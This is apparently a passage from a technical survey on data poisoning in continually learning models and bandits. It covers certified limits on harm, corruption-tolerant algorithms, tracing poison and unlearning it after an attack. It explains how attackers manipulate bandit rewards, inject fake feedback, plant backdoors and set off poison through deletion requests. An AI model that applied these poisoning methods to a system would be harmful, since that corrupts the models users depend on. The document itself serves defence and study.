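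The classifiers were linear and learned from the hinge loss, which is zero for confident correct answers and at least 1 for every wrong one. A certificate of 0.3 on this loss would therefore limit the average error rate to 30%. The tests used pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the stream poisoned. Three kinds of attack always did less harm than the certificate allowed. The gap could mean that the certificate was loose or that the attacks were weak.

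Another test used ratings of chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. A language model turned each prompt and answer into a fixed list of features, and a linear model learned to predict the rating from them. Some settings made the linear model much more vulnerable than others, and the certificate identified which ones. The guarantee covers only the linear model, not a chatbot trained on its predictions.

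Bose and colleagues also report that adding random noise to each update greatly reduced the error when estimating 20-dimensional means under attack. This is surprising because the update is linear, so independent zero-mean noise leaves the average shift unchanged and adds its own variance to the squared error. The certificate also rises as the noise increases. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

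Extending the method to deep networks is future work. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculates limits on what poisoning can do to a model trained by gradient descent. It assumes the attacker knows the architecture, starting weights, data and training settings. The limits are always valid but may be too loose to certify a safe model.

### What penalties can't guarantee

Hu and Duan study continual learners that, like EWC, penalise moving away from the previous weights. They classify attacks in three ways:

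- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the stream, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number.
- It is unbounded if the squared size of the change to a task can grow at least as fast as the number of tasks, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the changes have a nonzero average, and non-shifted if they are noise that averages to zero.

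| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guaranteed convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guaranteed convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Faster convergence with the robust-feature defence |

These definitions describe what happens as the stream grows, so a single experiment can't show whether poisoning is infrequent or frequent. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 count as infrequent if the attacker then stops, but as frequent if the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten.

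The first two rows come from the paper's Theorem 3.1. In some problem instances with all tasks drawn from the same distribution, no method of this penalty-based form can ensure convergence under either frequent shifted attacks or frequent, unbounded, non-shifted ones. The theorem doesn't show that penalties fail on every problem, or that a defence with other information must fail. It is therefore narrower than Hu and Duan's summary for the conference, which calls some attacks "fundamentally too powerful".

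The proof uses a learner that estimates a single number. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every task. If a share $P$ of the learner's starting error $e$ remains at the end, its expected final error is

$$\Delta + P\,(e - \Delta)$$

If the learner updates enough for $P$ to approach zero, the error approaches $\Delta$. If it updates too little for that, $P$ stays above zero and the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even on clean data. No penalty can prevent both problems, because the poisoned stream looks exactly like an honest one whose true value is higher by $\Delta$. A few trusted examples from outside the stream could distinguish the two.

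For the second kind of attack, the attacker adds independent noise with variance $M$ to each of $T$ tasks. The learner can do no better than average the tasks equally, which leaves a squared error of at least about $M/T$. This bound is 1 when $M = 100$ and there are 100 tasks, and it falls to 0.01 if $M$ stays at 100 while the number of tasks grows to 10,000. The attacker can keep the error from shrinking towards zero only by increasing the noise variance in proportion to the number of tasks.

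This theorem is compatible with the certificate for the running mean, because failure to converge doesn't determine how large the remaining error is. An attacker who controls 5% of the running mean's stream can keep the learner's error at 0.5 forever, so the learner never converges to the right answer, but the harm is still limited. The theorem's proof also assumes the attacker can poison every task, so it doesn't show how much harm poisoning a smaller share would do.

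### Comparing consecutive tasks

A big change in the weights can mean that the new task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting damage from earlier poison. Hu and Duan's first defence, task-to-task verification, distinguishes these cases by comparing the last two updates.

Suppose a model is a single number, and each task moves it 10% of the way to the task's value. Clean tasks have the true value, 0, but past poison has pushed the model to 5. Two clean tasks then change it by −0.5 and −0.45. The score is the second change minus 0.9 times the first, which is zero, so the defence classifies both tasks as clean. If the second task is instead poisoned and has a value of 10, the model moves up by 0.55 and the score is 1. Tasks before these two don't affect the score, because their effects cancel out.

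A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks is poisoned, so the method discards both and restores the model to its state before them. The method also misses slow attacks. If the attacker raised the tasks' value by 0.1 with each task, every score would be 0.01, but the value would reach 10 after 100 tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that attacks are infrequent.

For linear regression with poisoned labels and the same true weights in every task, Hu and Duan prove that the final error scales as $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the length of the stream. If $K$ doubles, the stream must be four times as long to reach the same error.

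The proof uses a very high detection threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 tasks to at most 5%, the general formula sets the threshold at about 45 times the typical score on clean data. It can be lower if the noise rarely takes extreme values. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a threshold of only 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, so it didn't test the version with the guarantee.

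Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images each and poisoned ten of the tasks. The defence detected every attack and kept accuracy close to an unattacked model's. The CIFAR-100 attack was easy to spot because it added 10 to each of an image's 768 features. The tasks were also random samples from one collection, so none introduced a new pattern that the defence might have mistaken for poison.

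### Limiting noise in weak features

The second defence is against attackers who can add bounded noise to every task. Discarding suspicious tasks doesn't help here, since the learner might have to discard them all.

Noise does the most harm in directions where the features are weak, because the data there provide little information about the right weights. Under EWC, the attacker can concentrate the noise on the weakest direction. Hu and Duan's robust-feature defence strengthens the penalty on vulnerable directions until the attacker would do equal damage in any of them. This slows learning in those directions, so the method balances the attacker's noise against the error that remains from earlier tasks.

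The proof that this speeds up convergence covers a special linear case in which the set of protected directions never changes. In simulations with eight features and ten tasks, the defence also reduced error faster than EWC. On CIFAR-100, where the attacker could poison every task, a model trained with the defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than one trained with EWC.

The replay method iCaRL did better than EWC against the ten large attacks but much worse against constant noise. Its stored clean images helped the model recover from the large attacks, but iCaRL had no penalty to limit the effect of the noise. So an operator has to decide which kind of attack is more likely before choosing between replay and penalties.

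### Learners that choose their own data

Some systems learn only about the options they choose. A website that shows one of several advertisements can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Researchers call this a bandit problem and each option an arm. The learner has to try enough arms to find the best one without wasting too many rounds on bad ones. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

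The learner's choices determine what data it gets, so a wrong estimate can keep it from collecting the data that would correct it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how little an attacker has to change to exploit this. The attacker sees which arm the learner has chosen, then changes the reward before the learner receives it. To promote a bad arm, the attacker lowers the rewards of all the others. Once those arms look worse, the learner rarely tries them, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward.

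Over $T$ rounds, the attacker's total change to the rewards grows only with $\log T$. One of the attacked learners usually picks the arm with the best average so far, but in round $t$ it picks at random with probability $1/t$. With two arms, it makes only about eight random choices in 10,000 rounds, and half of those are likely to be the arm the attacker wants anyway. In simulations, it chose the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. A second learner, UCB, adds a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The attack made it choose the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds.

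The attacker in these tests could make each change as large as they liked, which isn't possible if a reward is just a click or no click. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) limits the attacker to adding fake feedback of an ordinary size and doesn't let them change what real users submit. The attack still worked, and the amount of fake data it used grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The learner didn't filter or audit the feedback, and the analysis leaves out user identities.

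### Bandits that tolerate corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) measures an attack by its total corruption $C$. In each round, the attacker decides how to change every arm's reward before the learner picks an arm at random, and the largest of these changes is added to $C$. If the attacker controls 500 fake visits to a website and each reward is between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most 500.

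Ordinary algorithms can fail after very little corruption, because a few bad early results may make them permanently drop the best arm. The algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners in parallel, and those that act less often learn more slowly. The attacker can't predict which learner will act next, so one that acts in 1% of rounds receives only about 1% of the corruption. When a slow learner rules out an arm, the faster ones drop it too.

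BARBAR, the algorithm in Gupta, Koren and Talwar's *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), never drops an arm for good. It works in blocks of rounds that get longer, and tries arms that seem bad less often. In each block, it uses only the results of the previous block, so the effect of old corruption fades.

In BARBAR, corruption can also lengthen the next block, so the algorithm plays bad arms for more rounds. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the block lengths in advance and gives the spare rounds to the arm that looks best. This removes a factor of $K$, the number of arms, from the regret that corruption adds. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves a regret of order $\log T + C$, which matches the theoretical minimum.

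These guarantees fail against an attacker like Jun and colleagues', who acts after seeing the learner's choice. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains that randomness then no longer protects the learner. If the learner's regret is $R$ without an attack, an attacker with a budget of order $R$ can make the learner lose a fixed amount per round. A learner with very low regret on clean data can therefore be attacked with an especially small budget. Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, so attacking a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ could require a far larger budget than attacking one whose regret grows like $\log T$.

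If the operator knows a limit $C$ on the attacker's budget, the learner can add $C/N$ to the uncertainty of an arm it has tried $N$ times. With $C = 100$ and 1,000 tries, that adds 0.1. The learner then keeps trying an arm until its average reward is too far below another arm's for the attacker to have caused the difference.

The next table compares the guarantees for ten arms over a million rounds, with a total corruption of 100. $\Delta$ is an arm's gap from the best arm, which is 0.1 for each of the other nine. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

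| Algorithm | When the attacker acts | Limit on regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the choice | $KC\sum 1/\Delta$ | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Before the choice | $KC + \sum 1/\Delta$ | 1,090 |
| Hu and Chen | Before the choice | $C + \sum 1/\Delta + K/\Delta$ | 290 |
| Wang and colleagues, known budget | After the choice | $KC + \sum 1/\Delta$ | 1,090 |
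| Wang and colleagues, unknown budget | After the choice | $KC^2 + \sqrt{KT}$ | 103,000 |

Choosing a bad arm every time would lose only 100,000, so the last guarantee is worthless here and the first is nearly so. The missing constants can matter too. With these numbers and a 5% chance of failure, BARBAR's formula has it try each arm about 10,600 times before favouring any. Together, these tries take more than a tenth of the million rounds.

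### Guarantees based on timing

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi assume limits on when the poison can arrive instead of how much there is. They measure how long ago the earliest poison arrived and how long the attack lasted. Their defence trains many separate models, each on data from a limited period, and takes a vote of their predictions.

Suppose each model trains on three consecutive months of data and a new one joins every month. The 21 most recent models vote on whether an email is spam, and 16 say yes. An attacker has to change six votes to reverse the result. If the poisoning began no more than five months ago, it can have affected at most five models, so it can't have changed the answer. A three-month attack at any time can also affect at most five models, counting those whose training periods only partly overlap with it. A four-month attack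 could affect six, which is enough to reverse the result.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every example in those months. It also works with any type of model, including neural networks, because it depends only on a count of the models the poison could have reached. Bose and colleagues class this work as covering attackers who poison all the data at once, but the counting argument should extend to adaptive attackers if a poisoned model doesn't influence what honest users submit later.

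The vote protects an answer only if the models mostly agree, and the operator has to check this for each input. Older models also slow the system's response to new kinds of spam. An attacker who started long ago and never stopped could have poisoned every model, in which case there is no guarantee.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Limit on the attacker | Assumption about honest data | What it limits |
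|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Poisoning rate and admissible set | Fixed, known distribution | Long-run average harm |
| Hu and Duan, task-to-task verification | Fixed number of tasks, labels only | Same true weights in every task | Final error, which shrinks as tasks accumulate |
| Hu and Duan, robust features | Bounded noise that averages to zero | Same true weights, and a stable set of vulnerable directions | Final error, which shrinks as tasks accumulate |
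| Gupta and colleagues, Hu and Chen | Total corruption, chosen before the learner acts | Fixed average reward for each arm | Total reward lost |
| *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* | Start or duration of the attack | None, but arrival times must be reliable | Whether poison can change one answer |

The guarantees in the first four rows all assume that some part of the honest data stays the same, so concept drift can invalidate them even without an attacker. The last row avoids this with a weaker guarantee, that the system gives the same answer it would have given without the poison, even if that answer is wrong.

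An operator can't use any of these guarantees to predict how large an attack will be, but can recalculate the guarantee for several attack sizes. For the running mean, the limit rises from 0.1 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 0.5 at 5% and 2 at 20%. If the system can tolerate a shift of 0.5, the operator has to keep poisoned examples below 5% of the stream.

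## Undoing the damage after poisoning is found

An operator who finds poisoning should first stop the model from updating and stop any automatic deletion of old models, data and logs, because the repair may need all of them. They should then find when the model's behaviour changed, trace the responsible data, choose a repair and test the result.

### Finding when the behaviour changed

Suppose a model learns from its users every day, and the operator saves a copy every seven days. An attacker starts poisoning the stream on day 12, and the operator finds out on day 40, with saved copies from days 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. The operator can estimate when the behaviour changed by running the inputs that exposed the error through each copy.

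The last clean copy of the model is from day 7. After restoring it, the operator has to recheck 33 days of data and retrain the model on them, and only days 8 to 11 are free of poison. If training on one day's data takes two hours, the model needs 72 hours to catch up, including the time to train on data that arrive in the meantime.

Saving a copy every day would have reduced the 33 days to 29, and noticing the attack a week earlier would have reduced them to 26. Keeping old copies matters more than either, because an operator who kept only the latest four would have had no clean copy and would have had to start again from the model as it was before day 1.

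This test can date the start of the attack too late, because poison may be in the model before it has any visible effect, as in Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack. If the day-14 copy passes the test and the operator restores it, only 26 days need to be relearned, but three days of poison remain in the weights. Guessing too early is safer. An operator who wrongly suspects the attack began before day 7 has to relearn 40 days instead of 33, but the restored model contains no poison.

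### Tracing the responsible data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace poison from a single input that the model got wrong. They also need the model and its full training set. They search for groups of examples, because one poisoned example usually has little effect alone. Their method repeats three steps:

1. For each training example, estimate how unlearning it would change the model's last layer. Then split the examples into two clusters according to these effects.
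2. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster by training it to give every class equal probability on those examples, while training normally on the rest.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, treat that cluster as innocent and remove it from the search.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the average loss corresponded to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's answer. Making the model forget a cluster of clean examples raised this to 98%, while making it forget the poisoned examples lowered it to 0.1%. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Tracing took from two minutes for 762 face images to about three and a half hours for 2.6 million.

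If the stream in the 40-day example brings 10,000 examples a day, and 1% of them are poisoned from day 12, the 33 days contain 2,900 poisoned examples among 330,000. At Shan and colleagues' lowest rates, tracing would miss about 93 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 46 clean ones. The missed examples may be the least harmful. In a test with physical triggers such as glasses, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

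Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by placing extra examples between the honest and poisoned clusters. In a face-recognition test, this lowered the method's precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 21%.

The method finds only the data behind the observed error, so a separate backdoor could remain. An attacker might also craft an error that the method wrongly traces to an innocent supplier, so Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm any accusation. They tested the method only on fixed datasets. In a stream, an example may have been used to train a much earlier version of the model, and its effect on the current version could look quite different.

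*Delta-Influence* (2024) also starts from an affected input. It alters that input in several ways and looks for training examples whose estimated influence on it drops sharply, which happens consistently for poisoned examples but not for clean ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces an error to the devices that helped train a shared model, which is closer to what an operator with many users needs.

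### If the records are missing

If the operator recorded who sent each example, and the traced poison came from 50 accounts, the operator can remove everything those accounts sent. This also removes the 93 examples that tracing missed, if the same accounts sent them. The operator can also check what those accounts sent before day 12, which may correct the start date. Without these records, the operator has to judge every example separately or discard all 29 days of data from day 12 onwards.

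If the operator didn't keep the stream, they can restore the day-7 copy but can't retrain it on what came later. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) propose a repair for models whose training data are gone. The operator collects a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption, such as images containing the suspected trigger, uses them to estimate how the corruption changed the weights, and subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the operator has to know roughly what the poison looked like.

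### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for clean data to wash out the effect | A stream the attacker can no longer write to | The error may barely fade, and users face it in the meantime |
| Return to a saved model | A copy from before the attack | The model loses what it has learned since, and a copy saved too late contains poison |
| Retrain without the suspect data | The training data and a nearly complete list of the poison | Missed poison can plant the error again |
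| Unlearning: remove the poison's influence from the current model | Usually some or all of the poisoned examples | The error may survive, and accuracy may fall |

In the 40-day example, the operator combines two of these repairs by returning to the day-7 copy and retraining on the filtered data. The saved copy must include everything that persists between updates, such as replay buffers, normalisation statistics and an agent's notes. If the operator restores the weights but leaves the current replay buffer in place, the model can learn the poison again.

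Waiting for clean data to undo the poison works for a running mean but can fail for a linear model, where each example changes only the weights of its nonzero features. Suppose poison has pushed one feature's weight to 2, and this feature is zero in every clean example. Clean data will never change that weight, although a regularizer may slowly shrink it. If the model is instead retrained from zero on clean data, the weight stays at zero.

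Unlearning can do better than retraining when the operator has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining failed to remove the harm even when the operator knew 80% of the manipulated examples. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, that would leave 100 manipulated examples in place. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an unlearning method, weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the other data. It removed a simple backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

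Removing part of an attacker's data can also set off an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who submits poison along with examples that cancel its effect, then asks the operator to delete the cancelling examples. An operator should therefore also test the model after honouring deletion requests.

### Whether unlearning removes poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every type of poison tested. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, after an attack meant to lower overall accuracy.

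| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| SCRUB, which also pushes the model away from its old answers on the poison | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71% | 73% | 64% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 50% | 51% | 43% |
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
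| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Several methods did more harm than the poison. Continued training nearly matched full retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks that planted specific errors, even though ordinary accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent helped against planted errors in the image network, but not in GPT-2, a small language model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. Poisoned examples also move the weights in directions that clean data barely affect, as in the linear example above. Their evidence for both comes from linear and logistic models.

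*MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the operator had identified the poison, found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the attack. One method could make a model forget 2,500 mislabelled images without losing accuracy, but not 5,000. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to text summarisers in very small steps. It checks the model on 500 clean examples every ten steps and restores the previous version if performance falls below 95% of the original. These checks protect ordinary performance but don't show that the poison is gone.

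An attacker can also use carefully chosen examples to slow down the repair, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows for unlearning methods that come with a guarantee.

Further training can restore what a model was made to forget, which is a worry for models that keep learning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers forget unusual examples, such as odd pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, the same as for a model that had never seen them. After further training on other images alone, accuracy rose to nearly 100% with many of the forgetting methods, but stayed at 50% for a model retrained from scratch. If poison behaves the same way, a planted error could return during ordinary updates. The study didn't test poison, however, and its further training reused old images, whereas a model that learns from a stream receives new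 ones.

All of these unlearning tests used fixed datasets, and streams add another difficulty. In a running mean, suppose that a poisoned example $z$ arrived $n$ updates ago, when the mean was $m$. Compared with skipping that example, it has shifted today's mean by

$$\eta\,(1-\eta)^n\,(z-m)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $z = 10$, $m = 0$ and $n = 100$, the amount to subtract is about 0.037. Subtracting the 0.1 that the example originally added would overcorrect, so the operator needs to know when each example arrived. A neural network has no such simple formula, because each update depends on the weights left by earlier ones.

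### Filtering the data before relearning

The rechecked data need a filter before the model learns from them again. One candidate is the September 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, which uses the clustering filter described earlier. It protects a continual learner during training but doesn't repair one that is already poisoned. For each task, the method adds a small "expert" network on top of a frozen pre-trained one. The expert trains first on the examples that pass the filter, and then also on rejected examples that the method recovers. At test time, the method chooses the expert whose stored class averages are closest to the input.

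The method reached 90.94% accuracy with an attack success rate of 0.07% on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks with 5% of each task poisoned. In a separate test over three runs, the same design without its defences had similar accuracy (89.9%) but an attack success rate of 27.5%. The defences therefore removed most of the backdoor, while the high accuracy came mainly from the underlying design.

It is less clear how much recovering the rejected examples helps. In one test, adding that step raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, but in the three-run test, removing it left accuracy at 91%. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because this method trained for six passes over the data and the others for one. Each of the main results comes from a single run.

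To use the method, an operator must know where each task begins and which classes it contains, and the attacker must not have tampered with the pre-trained network. Lin and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the filter, and they leave continuous streams to future work. The daily stream in the 40-day example has no task boundaries, so the operator couldn't use the method unchanged. If a backdoor got past the filter, an operator who later identified the affected task might be able to retrain only that task's expert, but nobody has tested this repair.

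### Testing the repaired model

The operator should run the persistence test on the repaired model and compare its forgetting scores with those from before the attack. They should also check that it has relearned what honest users taught it between days 8 and 40.

Privacy tests can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. They check whether the model's loss on an example reveals that it was in the training data, and by this measure most of the methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tried seemed to work. In a stricter test, they added random noise to some training examples, kept a record of it, and checked after unlearning whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. This test showed that those methods had left traces of the examples in the model. An operator could run the same test on a copy of the model before relying on an unlearning method.

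If the repair used unlearning, the operator should repeat the persistence test after each new update, because the error might come back when learning resumes. They should also save the repaired copy in case they have to return to it.
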